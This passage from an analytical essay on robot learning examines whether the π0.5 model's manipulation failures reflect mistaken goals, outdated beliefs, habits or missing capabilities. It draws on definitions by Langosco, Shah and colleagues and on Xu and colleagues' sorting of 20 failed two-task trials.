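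The distances do not rule out a goal. An arm aiming at a fixed point should not veer towards an object 15 cm away, but an arm with the vaguer goal of picking up something near the usual place would. A better test would be to start the arm from an unusual position or put an obstacle in its path. If it found a new route to the old place, it would be behaving as though it had a goal. If it repeated the old movement and missed, that would suggest habit. Zhang and colleagues report no such test. Langosco and colleagues' definition involves the same choice, between a goal-directed agent and a "device".

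The error could also still be described as one of perception. Someone whose keys always hang by the door may reach for the hook even when the keys are in plain view on the table. We would normally say that this person wanted the keys and acted on an outdated belief about where they were, not that they wanted the hook. The direct route in π0.5 might similarly carry a memory of where the soup stands, which usually overrides what the camera shows. The cuts show that two influences compete, but not whether the stronger one is better described as a belief, a goal or a habit.

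Shah and colleagues' definition allows a firmer classification because it depends on capability. A correction without retraining was enough to bring out the robot's ability to reach the milk, so the original failure looks like one of goal. The correction did not help with the barbecue sauce, so that failure may be one of capability. Someone watching the uncorrected robot would see it miss both objects every time.

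### Twenty failures sorted by behaviour

Xu and colleagues classify π0.5's errors more definitely, using a much simpler method. They gave a real robot two tasks in a single instruction, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing it, then placing a pepper on a blue plate. π0.5 failed all 20 trials. They attribute 12 failures to *task identification* (carrying out the wrong subtask or switching at the wrong time) and 8 to *grounding* (an error about the instructed target within a task). With their own training method, also called APT, the robot succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, with 2 failures of task identification, 4 of grounding and 1 of physical execution.

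Xu and colleagues define these classes by the robot's behaviour and give no procedure for assigning them. They do not report blocking connections or inspecting the network's internal states in these trials, so the evidence for the classes is also behavioural. Some runs could plausibly be classed as either kind of error. In one, π0.5 put the objects from both tasks into the box and stopped. It may never have registered that there was a second task, or it may have registered the task and chosen the wrong container.

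The comparison with separate instructions is more informative. When a person gave the two tasks one at a time, π0.5 did about as well as APT, and rewording the instructions made almost no difference. All the objects were familiar from training. Something about the longer, combined instruction must therefore have caused most of the failures with it, which are unlikely to come from a general inability to recognise a pepper or a tea bag.

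That fits the 12 task-identification failures, which resemble goal errors. The 8 grounding failures are harder to classify. In one run, π0.5 finished the first task and then put the wrong object on the plate. It could have lost track of which object the instruction named, or the longer instruction could have weakened the link between the name and the object in view. Blocking the direct route from instruction to action might help distinguish these explanations. If the arm then went to the right object, the network had probably located it in the original run too.
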